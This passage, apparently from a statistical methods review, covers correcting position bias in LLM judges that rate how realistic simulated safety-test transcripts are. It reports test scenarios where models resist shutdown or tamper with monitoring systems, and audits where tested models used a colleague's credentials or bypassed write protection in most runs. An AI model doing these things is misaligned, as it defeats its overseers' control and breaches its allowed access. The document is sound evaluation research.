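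Of the 16 judges tested for both repeat reliability and position bias, two were very reliable but had strong position bias. This can happen because a judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeat reliability. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, and a position bias of 0.192. That bias means it chose the same slot in about 69% of comparisons, excluding ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

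Some judges had almost no position bias, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004). But GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) had more, so a recent model can still be biased. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning for those two, and the results might differ with it on.

The average can also hide changes of verdict, because a judge may favour the first slot in some pairs and the second in others. GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict in 12.7% of pairs on the same benchmark. On a harder benchmark, JudgeBench, the figure was 38%. The average preference and the share of verdicts that change are both worth recording.

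Position matters most when the two items are close in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers, but only weakly on length. So as simulations become more realistic, presentation order will probably decide more comparisons.

### Balanced win rates and single ratings

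Menon tested the realism win rate itself, using ten simulated transcripts and ten real ones from WildChat. In five of the simulations, the model under test could resist being shut down, and in the other five it could tamper with a system that monitored it. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both with reasoning on. Each judge compared every simulated transcript with every real one three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario.

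| Judge | Gap between positions | Win rate after balancing | Win rate implied by single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30–43 points | 28–45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7–9 points | 4.4–7% | 0% |

Balancing the orders removed the judges' preference for the second transcript, but the win rates still disagreed with the judges' ratings of single transcripts. For the last column, Menon averaged each transcript's three ratings and counted the transcript with the higher average in each pair as the winner.

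Part of the disagreement comes from this calculation. If a simulated transcript has an average rating of 4 and a real one has 5, the implied win rate is 0%, even though a judge whose ratings vary by a point or two would sometimes prefer the simulation. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the real transcripts got substantially higher ratings. The judges seem to have been less certain when they compared two transcripts directly.

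Which format is better depends on what the researchers want to know. A model in a safety test sees only its own conversation, which favors single ratings. But nobody has asked it to look for signs of a test, so neither format reproduces its situation. Menon leaves the question open and recommends using the win rate alongside other measures. The study is small, with two judges from one company, but the disagreement is large enough that a balanced win rate of 40% doesn't show that the judge can barely tell the difference.

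### Real sessions against real sessions

Even in balanced comparisons, a 50% win rate may be the wrong standard for a particular set of transcripts. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, harmful requests consistently lost to ordinary ones. In the same study, simulations of a shutdown scenario won only 15% to 19% of comparisons after the scenario was rewritten. Equally alarming real transcripts would probably show some of the same shortfall from 50%.

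A real-against-real baseline measures this directly. The judge compares some real items with a reference set of other real items, then compares the synthetic items with the same reference set. If the judge compares every real item in a pool with every other, the average win rate is exactly 50% whatever the judge does, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. The baseline becomes informative when the team calculates it separately for each position, or for a group of real items that closely matches the synthetic ones.

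Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an especially close match. They cut off real coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public dataset, partway through. A model called the auditor then played the user and made up command results for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test responded. The auditor steered the session towards a situation in which the tested model might overstep its instructions. In one scenario, the model's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file.

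For the realism check, Lim and Neo used 90 audits, one for each combination of ten real sessions, three tested models and three scenarios. A judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions. It also compared the ten original sessions with the same 30.

| Transcripts | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 0.43 |
| Continuations of those sessions | 0.42 |
| Audits built from scratch | 0.29 |

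The sessions with simulated turns scored 0.42, but the untouched originals scored only 0.43, so the simulated turns don't explain most of the 8-point gap between 0.42 and 0.50. The paired difference between each session and its continuations averaged −0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to +0.015. The data are therefore consistent with no loss of realism, or with a loss of up to 4 points.

The mistake can go the other way too. If the originals had won 0.58 of their comparisons and the continuations 0.50, the continuations would have looked perfect by the usual standard of 0.50, despite scoring 0.08 below the originals.

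The originals may have fallen below 0.50 by chance, since there were only ten of them and win rates differed widely between sessions. These differences accounted for 92% of the variance in the audits' win rates. Lim and Neo also selected the originals differently from the reference set, spreading them across many code repositories and requiring at least six turns. Comparing each audit with its own source removes most of the effect of such differences.

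The 30 reference sessions comprised 20 benign sessions and 10 in which the agent had really misbehaved. Like Kissane and colleagues' mixed set, this mixture was meant to stop the judge from spotting the simulation by its subject, in this case misbehaviour. It seems to have worked reasonably well. In the scenario with a write-protected file, the tested models bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of all audits, but that scenario's win rate in the realism check was only 0.009 below that of the originals.

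The judge could also have identified the audits by their length. When Lim and Neo cut each audit and its source to the same number of turns, the win rates were 0.44 and 0.45, so length made little difference.

The continuations were hard to detect because the judge saw the genuine part of each session along with the simulated part, and because the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had also written the simulated turns. This model may also be a fairly weak detector. Audits built from scratch won 29% of comparisons with it as the judge, whereas those of Ahlqvist and colleagues won 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. The two studies used different scenarios and real transcripts, but a stronger judge might well find a difference between the continuations and their sources.

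### Dividing, subtracting and using log odds

Once a team has a baseline for each position, it has to decide how to apply those baselines. In an invented example, synthetic items win 0.25 of their comparisons when they come first and 0.525 when they come second. Real items in the same positions win 0.354 and 0.646 of their comparisons against other real items.

| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
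| Synthetic items' win rate | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| Real items' win rate | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Synthetic divided by real | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Synthetic minus real | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Difference in log odds | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Corrected win rate | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The items are the same in both columns, so a good correction should give the same result in both. Division doesn't, and makes the synthetic items look more realistic when they come second. Subtraction comes closer, and the log odds agree to two decimal places.

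The log odds (the logit) of a win rate are negative when the rate is below 0.5. For the first position, the calculation is

$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75} - \ln\frac{0.354}{0.646} = -1.10 - (-0.60) = -0.50$$

For the second position, the corrected log-odds are 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. The team converts this back into a win rate with $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, which is 0.38. This is how often the synthetic items would beat real ones if position had no effect.

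Division can also give values above 1. Suppose a different batch of synthetic items is more convincing than the real ones by 0.50 in log-odds. These items would win 0.475 of their comparisons when shown first and 0.750 when shown second. Dividing by the real win rates gives 1.34 and 1.16, although the advantage is the same in both positions. The highest possible value also depends on position, because an item that always wins would score 1 / 0.354 = 2.82 when shown first and 1 / 0.646 = 1.55 when shown second. The log-odds method gives a corrected win rate of 0.62 in both positions, and its results are always between 0 and 1.

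Dividing by the baseline makes sense in some cases. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how often the maintainers of software projects would accept code written by AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The study therefore reports a 34% approval rate for a model as 50% of the human baseline. This is exactly right if maintainers reject 32% of good changes at random and never approve a bad one. Position bias works differently, because an item loses wins in one position and gains them in the other.

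For Lim and Neo's results, division gives 0.98 for the continuations and 0.67 for the audits built from scratch. The log-odds method gives corrected win rates of 0.49 and 0.35. A corrected win rate of 0.50 is neutral because the correction already accounts for the originals' 0.43.

### The model behind the correction

Subtracting log odds assumes a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and predicts who wins from the difference. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, an item's log odds of winning are its own strength minus its opponent's. Position bias requires one more term:

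$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \lambda_s - \lambda_r + b\,d$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge picks the synthetic item, $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$ measure how realistic the judge finds the synthetic and the real item, and $b$ is the advantage of coming second. The value of $d$ is +1 when the synthetic item comes second and −1 when it comes first. *DIAL* (2026) traces the order term to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

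Two equally realistic real items have no difference in realism, so their log odds are just $b$ or $-b$. Subtracting the matching value from the synthetic item's log odds leaves $\lambda_s - \lambda_r$, the difference in realism between the synthetic and real items. In the invented case, $b$ is 0.60 and this difference is −0.50.

A team that has run both orders can get the same answer without real-against-real comparisons. Averaging the synthetic items' two log odds cancels $b$, because (−1.10 + 0.10) / 2 = −0.50. The baseline is still useful in three situations:

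- The team has results for only one order.
- The real items that match the synthetic ones tend to win or lose against the reference set, as Lim and Neo's originals did.
- The team wants to check the model. Half the difference between the synthetic items' log odds should be about the same as the $b$ measured on real pairs. Here both are 0.60, but only because the example was built to fit.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends a model of this type over average win rates and notes that ordinary logistic regression software can fit it. If the judge returns probabilities instead of verdicts, a quick test for position bias is to add the probability that A wins when A comes first to the probability that B wins when B comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that the sum should be 1 without position bias. In the invented case, it is 0.25 + 0.475 = 0.725.

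### Why averaging the win rates isn't enough

Averaging the win rates directly gives (0.25 + 0.525) / 2 = 0.39 in the invented case, close to the corrected 0.38. The two methods can differ much more when the position bias is stronger. In the next table, every judge has the same log-odds difference of −1 against the synthetic item, and only the position bias varies.

| How often the judge picks the second of two equal items | Synthetic wins, shown first | Synthetic wins, shown second | Average win rate | Corrected win rate |
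|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 65% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The judge in the last row almost always picks the second item, so the synthetic item wins nearly half the time whatever its quality. Averaging the two orders keeps position bias from favouring either item, but it also pulls the win rate towards 0.50, which makes the synthetic items look more realistic than the judge would rate them without position bias.

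*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect, showing that for items of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the log odds by about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the difference between how often the judge picks each position when the items are equally good. A judge that splits 90 to 10 has a $D$ of 0.8, so only 36% of the true log odds remain. Across 15 real judges, the predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99, on a logarithmic scale, with the shrinkage observed on new prompts. One judge in the study, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, picked the first answer in more than 99% of comparisons.

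This effect explains only a little of the disagreement in Menon's study. Even with the least favourable combination of the published figures, replacing the average with log odds would lower Sonnet 4.5's 28% to about 21%, still far above 0%.

It does change the comparison between Menon's two judges. Opus 4.5's gap of 8 points looks much smaller than Sonnet 4.5's 36, but a judge that rarely picks the simulation can't have a large gap. If it picks the simulation 4.4% of the time on average, the gap can't exceed 8.8 points, since the lowest possible win rate is 0%. Taking figures near the middle of each range, Opus would pick the simulation about 2% of the time in first position and 10% in second, and Sonnet about 18% and 54%. In both cases $b$ is about 0.85, so Opus may be just as sensitive to order as Sonnet but much better at recognising simulations. The estimate for Opus is rough because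 it is based on only a handful of wins.

The same reasoning applies to improvements in realism. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, the simulator revised its actions using criticism from the model under test. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% on Claude Opus 4.8. The increase on Sonnet is about three times as large in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log odds (1.15, against 1.31 on Opus). Such before-and-after comparisons don't need a real-against-real baseline, because it would be the same for both figures and cancel out.

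### What swapping cannot correct

A team can estimate position bias by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. Swapping the order can't isolate the effect of a property of the items themselves, such as length. If every simulated transcript is longer than every real one, a judge might reject the simulations because it associates length with tests or because they are unrealistic in other ways, and its verdicts would be the same in either case.

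In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that, in the Bradley–Terry model, any change in the assumed preference for length can be offset exactly by changing the items' strengths, so more comparisons don't help to separate the two. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. The order term doesn't have this problem, and their estimates of its direction differed between judges. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B favoured the first position by 1.08 in log odds, equivalent to picking it about 75% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite favoured the second by 1.30, equivalent to about 79%.

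To handle item properties, they present the same content in two versions, such as a short and a long one, and have the judge compare each with other items. Lim and Neo's test with equal lengths has a similar purpose. For a realism study, the simplest version is to cut some real transcripts short and see how their win rate changes.

### Setting up the comparisons

The real-against-real comparisons need the same prompt as the real-against-synthetic ones. Kissane and colleagues tell the judge in their prompt that one transcript is synthetic and the other real. That is false when both are real, but with a more accurate prompt the baseline would measure a different bias. The baseline should also never pair a real transcript with itself, since an identical pair can reveal a preference for a position but not how one real transcript fares against others.

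Comparing 10 synthetic transcripts with a reference set of 30 real ones, in both orders, takes 600 comparisons. Doing the same for the 10 matching real transcripts, which are not in the reference set, brings the total to 1,200. Every call contains two transcripts, which can be expensive for long coding sessions.

Log odds are undefined at win rates of 0% and 100%, which can occur with strong judges. In a small trial by Menon using a different way of generating simulations, Opus 4.5 never picked the simulation in 50 comparisons, even in the position it favoured. A common fix is to add half a win and half a loss to every count, but a single verdict can still change the log odds by more than 1, from −4.6 for no wins in 50 to −3.5 for one. At rates this low, it is better to report the counts and say that the judge nearly always identifies the simulation.

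The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of evidence. Menon's 300 comparisons per scenario involve only five simulated transcripts, so one unusually convincing transcript would affect 60 comparisons. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole transcripts, keeping each transcript's comparisons together, including both orders. Lim and Neo similarly treated their 90 audits as ten sessions when calculating the interval for the paired difference.

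## Does the correction help?

Chen and Zhong measured how well LENS predicts the performance of trained models with and without the correction. The correction helped in some settings and hurt in others, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Results with the main judge

The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. "Top three" is the average performance, in percent, of the models trained on the three datasets that scored highest.

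| Task | Candidate datasets | Spearman, corrected | Spearman, uncorrected | Top three, corrected | Top three, uncorrected | Average of all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 32 | .38 | .24 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Database queries (three databases) | 8 each | .46 | .43 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 37.8 |
| Image classification (three groups) | 6 each | .08 | −.04 | 57.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
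| Web navigation | 65 | .15 | .08 | 26.3 | 26.0 | 25.8 |

The corrected score has the higher correlation on all four tasks, but the practical benefit is smaller. On the headlines, the correction adds one percentage point to the performance of the top three, and on the database queries it adds nothing.

The correction also had opposite effects on different databases, which the averages don't show. It helped on the database about computer-science students (.41 against .18) but hurt on the ones about the app store (.46 against .55) and movies (.50 against .56).

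For the images, the whole gain comes from the first of three groups of classes, where the correlation was −.28 with the correction and −.68 without it. Both scores tended to rank better datasets lower in that group, but the corrected score did so less strongly. The correction made no difference in one of the other two groups (.20 with and without it) and made the ranking slightly worse in the other (.31 with it, .37 without). Chen and Zhong write that the corrected 32B score correlates positively with performance on every task and split, but its correlation in the first image group was negative.

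With the 7B judge, the correction barely changed the Spearman correlation on the headlines (.25 against .26), while the Pearson correlation rose from .17 to .33. The top three datasets did slightly worse with the correction, at 50.5% against 51.2% without it. The Spearman correlation and the top-three result are more relevant for choosing a dataset, because Pearson can rise when a few extreme datasets move closer to a straight line, which doesn't help a team that only wants the best one.

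On the headlines, the choice of method mattered more than the correction. The best proxy measured how varied a dataset's items are, which requires neither a judge nor real data. It correlated with performance at .68.

### Results with other judges

Chen and Zhong also compared the two scores across a wider set of judges:

| Task and measure | Judges compared | Correction better | Equal | Correction worse |
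|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, Spearman | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Headlines, Pearson | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Database queries, Spearman | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

They write that the correction consistently raises the correlations, but it lowered the Spearman correlation on the headlines and reduced GPT-4.1's correlation from .28 to .07.

The counts are also too small to show that the correction usually hurts on headlines or usually helps on database queries. If the correction were equally likely to help or hurt each judge, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 6 would occur 29% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than these percentages suggest, because all the judges ranked the same datasets and their results are therefore not fully independent.

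Chen and Zhong suggest that strong judges are already well calibrated, so the correction mainly adds noise. That is plausible, because better judges tend to have smaller baselines for "synthetic", and dividing by a smaller baseline is less stable. But the two Qwen judges don't fit the pattern. On the headlines, the larger one gained .14 from the correction and the smaller one lost .01. Even if GPT-4.1 was well calibrated, it ranked these datasets hardly better than the 7B Qwen model did, with uncorrected correlations of .28 and .26.

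The choice of judge can matter more than the correction. On the headlines, the corrected score's correlation was .38 when Qwen2.5-32B was the judge, .28 with Ministral-8B, .10 with Gemma-3-12B and .07 with GPT-4.1.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. *RoSE*, a related paper by Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, looks for a way to choose which language model should generate training data, but doesn't test LENS's correction. It reports that intrinsic metrics, which assess the generated data without testing a trained model on human-labelled examples, correlate poorly with performance.

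Repeating the comparison with a newer judge would be fairly easy. Chen and Zhong published their code and the performance of all their trained models, so a replication wouldn't require training anything.

### How much of the difference is chance

The table gives the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation across Chen and Zhong's five random draws of real inputs.

| Task | 7B, corrected | 7B, uncorrected | 32B, corrected | 32B, uncorrected |
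|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | .23 | .12 | .09 | .07 |
| Database queries | .39 | .32 | .22 | .17 |
| Image classification | .47 | .47 | .40 | .33 |
| Web navigation | .15 | .11 | .09 | .15 |

The corrected score varied more in six of the eight comparisons. We would expect this, because the corrected score depends on the real inputs through its baselines as well as through the rubric.

The extra variation matters because a team normally has only one set of real inputs. With the 7B judge on the headlines, the two scores had almost the same average correlation, but the range within one standard deviation of the average was .02 to .48 with the correction and .14 to .38 without it. A team using the correction would therefore take a larger risk for no average gain.

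A rough calculation shows which of the 32B judge's differences are larger than this variation would explain. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference of .14 on the headlines, averaged over the five draws, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{.09^2 + .07^2}{5}} \approx .05$$

The difference is almost three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to which real inputs were drawn. The gain on the computer-science database is just under two standard errors, and the gain on web navigation and the losses on the other two databases are all less than one. A better calculation would use the difference within each draw, since both scores used the same real inputs.

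The number of candidate datasets is a separate source of uncertainty, and repeated draws of real inputs don't reduce it. With 32 datasets, a correlation of .38 has a 95% interval of roughly .03 to .65. With 8 datasets, the interval for .46 is about −.4 to .9. A Spearman correlation has to reach about .74 with 8 datasets, or .89 with 6, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the LENS results on the databases or the images is close to these thresholds.

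In a ranking of eight datasets, swapping two adjacent datasets changes the correlation by between .02 and .17. The difference between .46 and .43 on the database queries is therefore about the smallest possible.

Trying many versions of a score makes a high correlation by luck more likely. Chen and Zhong tried more than 7,700 weighted combinations of five proxies on the movie database, and the best reached a correlation of .89, against .65 for the best single proxy. A random ranking of eight datasets reaches at least .89 about once in 440 tries. Many of the combinations are nearly identical, so they don't amount to 7,700 separate tries, but a search this large could still find a high correlation by luck. A team that tried many floors, scales and prompts and kept whichever matched a handful of known results would run the same risk.

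The best evidence for the correction is the 32B judge's result on the headlines task, but six of the eight judges did worse with the correction on that task. The evidence doesn't justify applying the correction by default.

### What the uncorrected score leaves out

It's not entirely clear what the correction is compared with. Chen and Zhong call the uncorrected score "biased", but their description of LENS gives formulas only for the corrected score, and the instructions for their code don't define the uncorrected one. It could be the judge's average raw score for "real" or the real share calculated without baselines.

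These can give different rankings, as they do for the two invented candidates in the earlier section on the arithmetic:

| Score | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score for "real" | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tied |
| Raw score for "real" divided by its baseline | 0.83 | 1.00 | Candidate 2 |
| Real share without baselines | 0.60 | 0.50 | Candidate 1 |
| Real share with baselines | 0.33 | 0.45 | Candidate 2 |

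Chen and Zhong's comparison tests the baselines and the real share together if the uncorrected score was the raw score for "real", but only the baselines if it was the share without baselines. Either way, the results can't separate the effects of dividing by the baseline, taking the share and averaging over the two lists of differences. One of these steps might help while another cancels the gain.

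Averaging over the two lists would be especially useful to test separately, because it doubles the number of judge calls. If one list ranked the candidates as well as two do, a team could use the saved calls on more real inputs.

Chen and Zhong also used the corrected score to pick individual headlines from a pool of 29,235 that combined all the synthetic datasets. A model trained on the selected headlines scored 54.8%, compared with 50.5% for the top three whole datasets with the same 7B judge. The correction could matter a lot here, since the pooled headlines come from datasets with different baselines. But Chen and Zhong don't report how selection with the uncorrected score performs, so the improvement may come from choosing headlines one by one rather than from the correction.

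### Evidence from other corrections

Other ways of correcting a judge have had similarly mixed results. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies on five judges. The strategies change the prompt or combine several verdicts, and none uses a baseline from real data. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so these judges are also old.

In the strongest strategy on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step. It compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Soumik also tested this strategy on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

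| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined strategy | Change on MT-Bench | Change on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +4.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | +0.7 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | −0.5 | −7.0 |

The percentages show how often the judge agreed with the human label. On MT-Bench, the judges with the lowest agreement at the start gained the most. This fits Chen and Zhong's suggestion that good judges have less to gain. Part of the pattern may be chance, though, since a judge that scored low by chance with the plain prompt would tend to improve anyway. Only the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain statistically significant after adjusting for the 20 comparisons in the study. With 400 pairs, the test could reliably detect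 only changes of about 4 to 5 points or more.

The treatment of ties explains much of the difference between the benchmarks. Humans labelled 24% of MT-Bench cases as ties, but Llama called a tie in only 4% with the plain prompt. The combined strategy raised this to 20%. On LLMBar there is always a better answer, so every tie is an error. A correction that helps a judge on one kind of data can therefore make it much worse on another.

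Soumik's results also show that a judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. Claude strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose the formatted version, it scored 0.68 with the plain prompt and 0.73 with the combined strategy. Its agreement with the human labels still rose by 11.5 points. A team therefore needs to check whether a correction improves the final rankings as well as whether it reduces the measured bias.

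### A test before adopting the correction

A team can test this on datasets whose correct order it already knows. It needs real items and some fakes, but no labels and no trained models. With 500 real items, the test could work like this:

1. Set aside 200 real items as test items, use another 200 to write the rubrics and use the last 100 to measure the baselines.
2. Make graded copies of the test items by replacing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of them with fakes from one generator. Do the same with a second generator that makes different kinds of mistakes. With the untouched original, this gives nine datasets.
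3. Run the full LENS procedure on each dataset, with its own rubric and its own baselines.
4. Calculate the corrected and uncorrected scores from the same stored answers, and count how many pairs of datasets each score puts in the wrong order.
5. Reassign the 500 real items at random and repeat the test, at least five times in all.

Each dataset should have its own rubric. If all nine shared one rubric and one set of baselines, the correction could barely change the datasets' order, so the test would find no difference between the scores, whatever the correction does in practice.

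Each generator's series has five datasets, including the original, so it has ten pairs with a known order, and the two series together have 20. There's no correct order between a dataset with 20% of its items from one generator and a dataset with 20% from the other. Random ranking would get about ten of the 20 pairs wrong. The results below are invented.

| Draw | Uncorrected: pairs in the wrong order | Corrected: pairs in the wrong order | Difference |
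|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The correction prevents 1.6 errors per draw on average, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.0. The real interval would be somewhat wider, because the draws reuse the same 500 items. This result would support using the correction with this judge on this kind of data, but not with another judge.

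As a second check, the untouched test items should rank first in both series, and their average real share should be close to the neutral point measured on other real items. If a dataset with 30% fakes scores higher than the untouched items, some feature of the fakes, such as their tidiness, is probably still raising the judge's score after the correction.

The fakes have to be about as hard to spot as the synthetic items the team wants to assess. If both scores put every pair in the right order, the test is too easy and needs smaller steps or better fakes. If both get about half the pairs wrong, the judge can't do the task and no correction will help. For agent transcripts, the team can set each fake's grade by the number of simulated turns it adds to a real session.

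One run of the test takes 10,800 judge calls, and five runs take 54,000. A team that can't make that many calls can use fewer test items or a single generator, but should keep the repeated draws. The team can also use the stored answers to calculate all four scores in the table of invented candidates, and to try each list of differences separately. This requires no extra calls and shows which steps of the correction are useful.

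When the team then scores its actual candidates, it should compare the corrected and uncorrected rankings. If the same dataset comes first in both, the correction doesn't affect the choice. If the top datasets differ and the test found no clear difference between the scores, the team can treat the leading candidates as tied. If it also has a few labelled real examples, it can train a small model on each candidate to decide between them.

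## What real inputs cannot show, and other corrections

If a judge answers "very likely" to every question about every item, all its baselines are 4 and every item gets a real share of 0.5, which is also the neutral point. Under LENS, every synthetic dataset then looks exactly like real data, although the judge hasn't distinguished anything. A judge that answers at random gives a similar result, because its scores for synthetic and real items have the same average. Real inputs alone therefore can't show whether such a result comes from a very good dataset or a useless judge.

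Low scores have the same problem. If real items average only 0.8 for "synthetic", the judge may be recognising them correctly, or it may be reluctant to call anything synthetic. The two invented judges below give real items identical scores:

| | Reluctant judge | Skilled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real items' averages ("real", "synthetic") | 3.2, 0.8 | 3.2, 0.8 |
| Known fakes' averages ("real", "synthetic") | 3.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 3.2 |
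| $k$ from real items only | 4 | 4 |
| Real share of an item that scores 2 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $k$ from equal numbers of real items and fakes | 4 | 1 |
| Real share of the same item with that $k$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |

LENS corrects both judges by the same amount, although only the first is biased. For the skilled judge, scores of 2 and 2 lie exactly halfway between real items and fakes. A baseline built from equal numbers of real items and fakes gives this midpoint, because the judge's correct recognitions in the two groups cancel out.

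In the earlier invented table of ten real and ten fake headlines, $k$ is 1.55 when calculated from the real headlines alone and 0.95 from all twenty. Nearly all of LENS's correction there would have come from the judge's ability to recognise real headlines. The balanced baseline isn't perfect either, since it assumes that the judge recognises real and fake items about equally well.

### Known fakes as a positive control

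Laboratories run a positive control, a sample that should trigger a reaction, to check that a test works at all. Known fakes do the same job here. Two rates describe how a judge performs on items of known origin. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of real items that it calls real, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of fakes that it calls fake. Youden's index combines them:

$$J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

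A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, while a judge that guesses or calls everything real has a $J$ of 0.

The index depends on how the team turns scores into verdicts. In the invented table, if the team counts a headline as real when its "real" score is 3 or more, the judge accepts nine of the ten real headlines and rejects four of the ten fakes, so $J$ is 0.3. If the team counts a headline as real only when its "real" score is higher than its "synthetic" score, the judge accepts five real headlines and rejects all ten fakes, so $J$ is 0.5. Dividing every item's odds by one constant only moves the cutoff between the two verdicts, which trades one kind of error for the other.

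Obvious fakes can show that a judge is useless but not that it is good enough, so the control also needs some fakes about as convincing as the data in question.

### Estimating how much of a corpus is real

The missing error rate matters most when a corpus mixes real and synthetic items. Suppose a team buys customer queries and suspects that the seller padded them with generated ones. A judge labels 48% of the queries as real. In a test on items of known origin, the judge correctly labels 90% of the real ones and 70% of the generated ones.

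Dividing by the real baseline gives 0.48 / 0.90 = 0.53, but this doesn't account for the fakes that the judge mistakenly labels real. If the corpus contained no real queries, the judge would still label 30% of it real, and the division would give 0.33.

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses both error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If $\theta$ is the true proportion of real items, the proportion that the judge calls real is

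$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts real items that the judge accepts, and the second counts fakes that it accepts. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.48 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.30$$

In a corpus of 1,000 queries, that means 300 are real and 700 are fake. The judge accepts 270 of the real ones and 210 of the fakes, which adds up to the 480 it calls real. If a judge calls everything real, the formula gives 0/0, so the team can't mistake its output for a good result.

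The same reasoning works for average scores, because the average over a mixture lies between the averages of its parts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{corpus average} - \text{fake average}}{\text{real average} - \text{fake average}}$$

In the invented table, real headlines average 3.1 for "real" and fakes average 2.1. A corpus that averages 2.5 is 40% of the way from the fake average to the real one, so it would be about 40% real, whereas dividing by the real baseline would give 0.81. With two baselines, an added constant disappears in the subtractions, so it makes no difference whether the team stores the answers as 0 to 4 or 1 to 5. A multiplier also cancels. Using both baselines therefore removes compression of the scores, which dividing by or subtracting a single baseline cannot do. However, the result is unstable if the real and fake averages are close together.

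For an entirely synthetic dataset, the formula measures where the dataset lies between the known fakes and the real data, rather than how much of it is real. That position depends on which fakes the team chose, so candidates are comparable only if they are measured against the same fakes.

### How precise the estimate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Their interval accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in $p$. Before small adjustments for limited samples, the variance is

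$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the size of the corpus, $m_0$ the number of known fakes and $m_1$ the number of known-real items. The denominator is $J^2$, so halving $J$ doubles the width of the interval if the numerator stays the same.

With 1,000 queries, 100 known fakes and 100 known-real items, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the example runs from 0.17 to 0.41. With only 20 fakes and 20 real items, it runs from 0 to 0.52. About three quarters of the variance with the larger samples comes from the known fakes, so judging more of the corpus would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of labelled items between the two groups. Under that rule, the 200 items would be split into about 130 fakes and 70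 real items, which would narrow the interval by about 7%.

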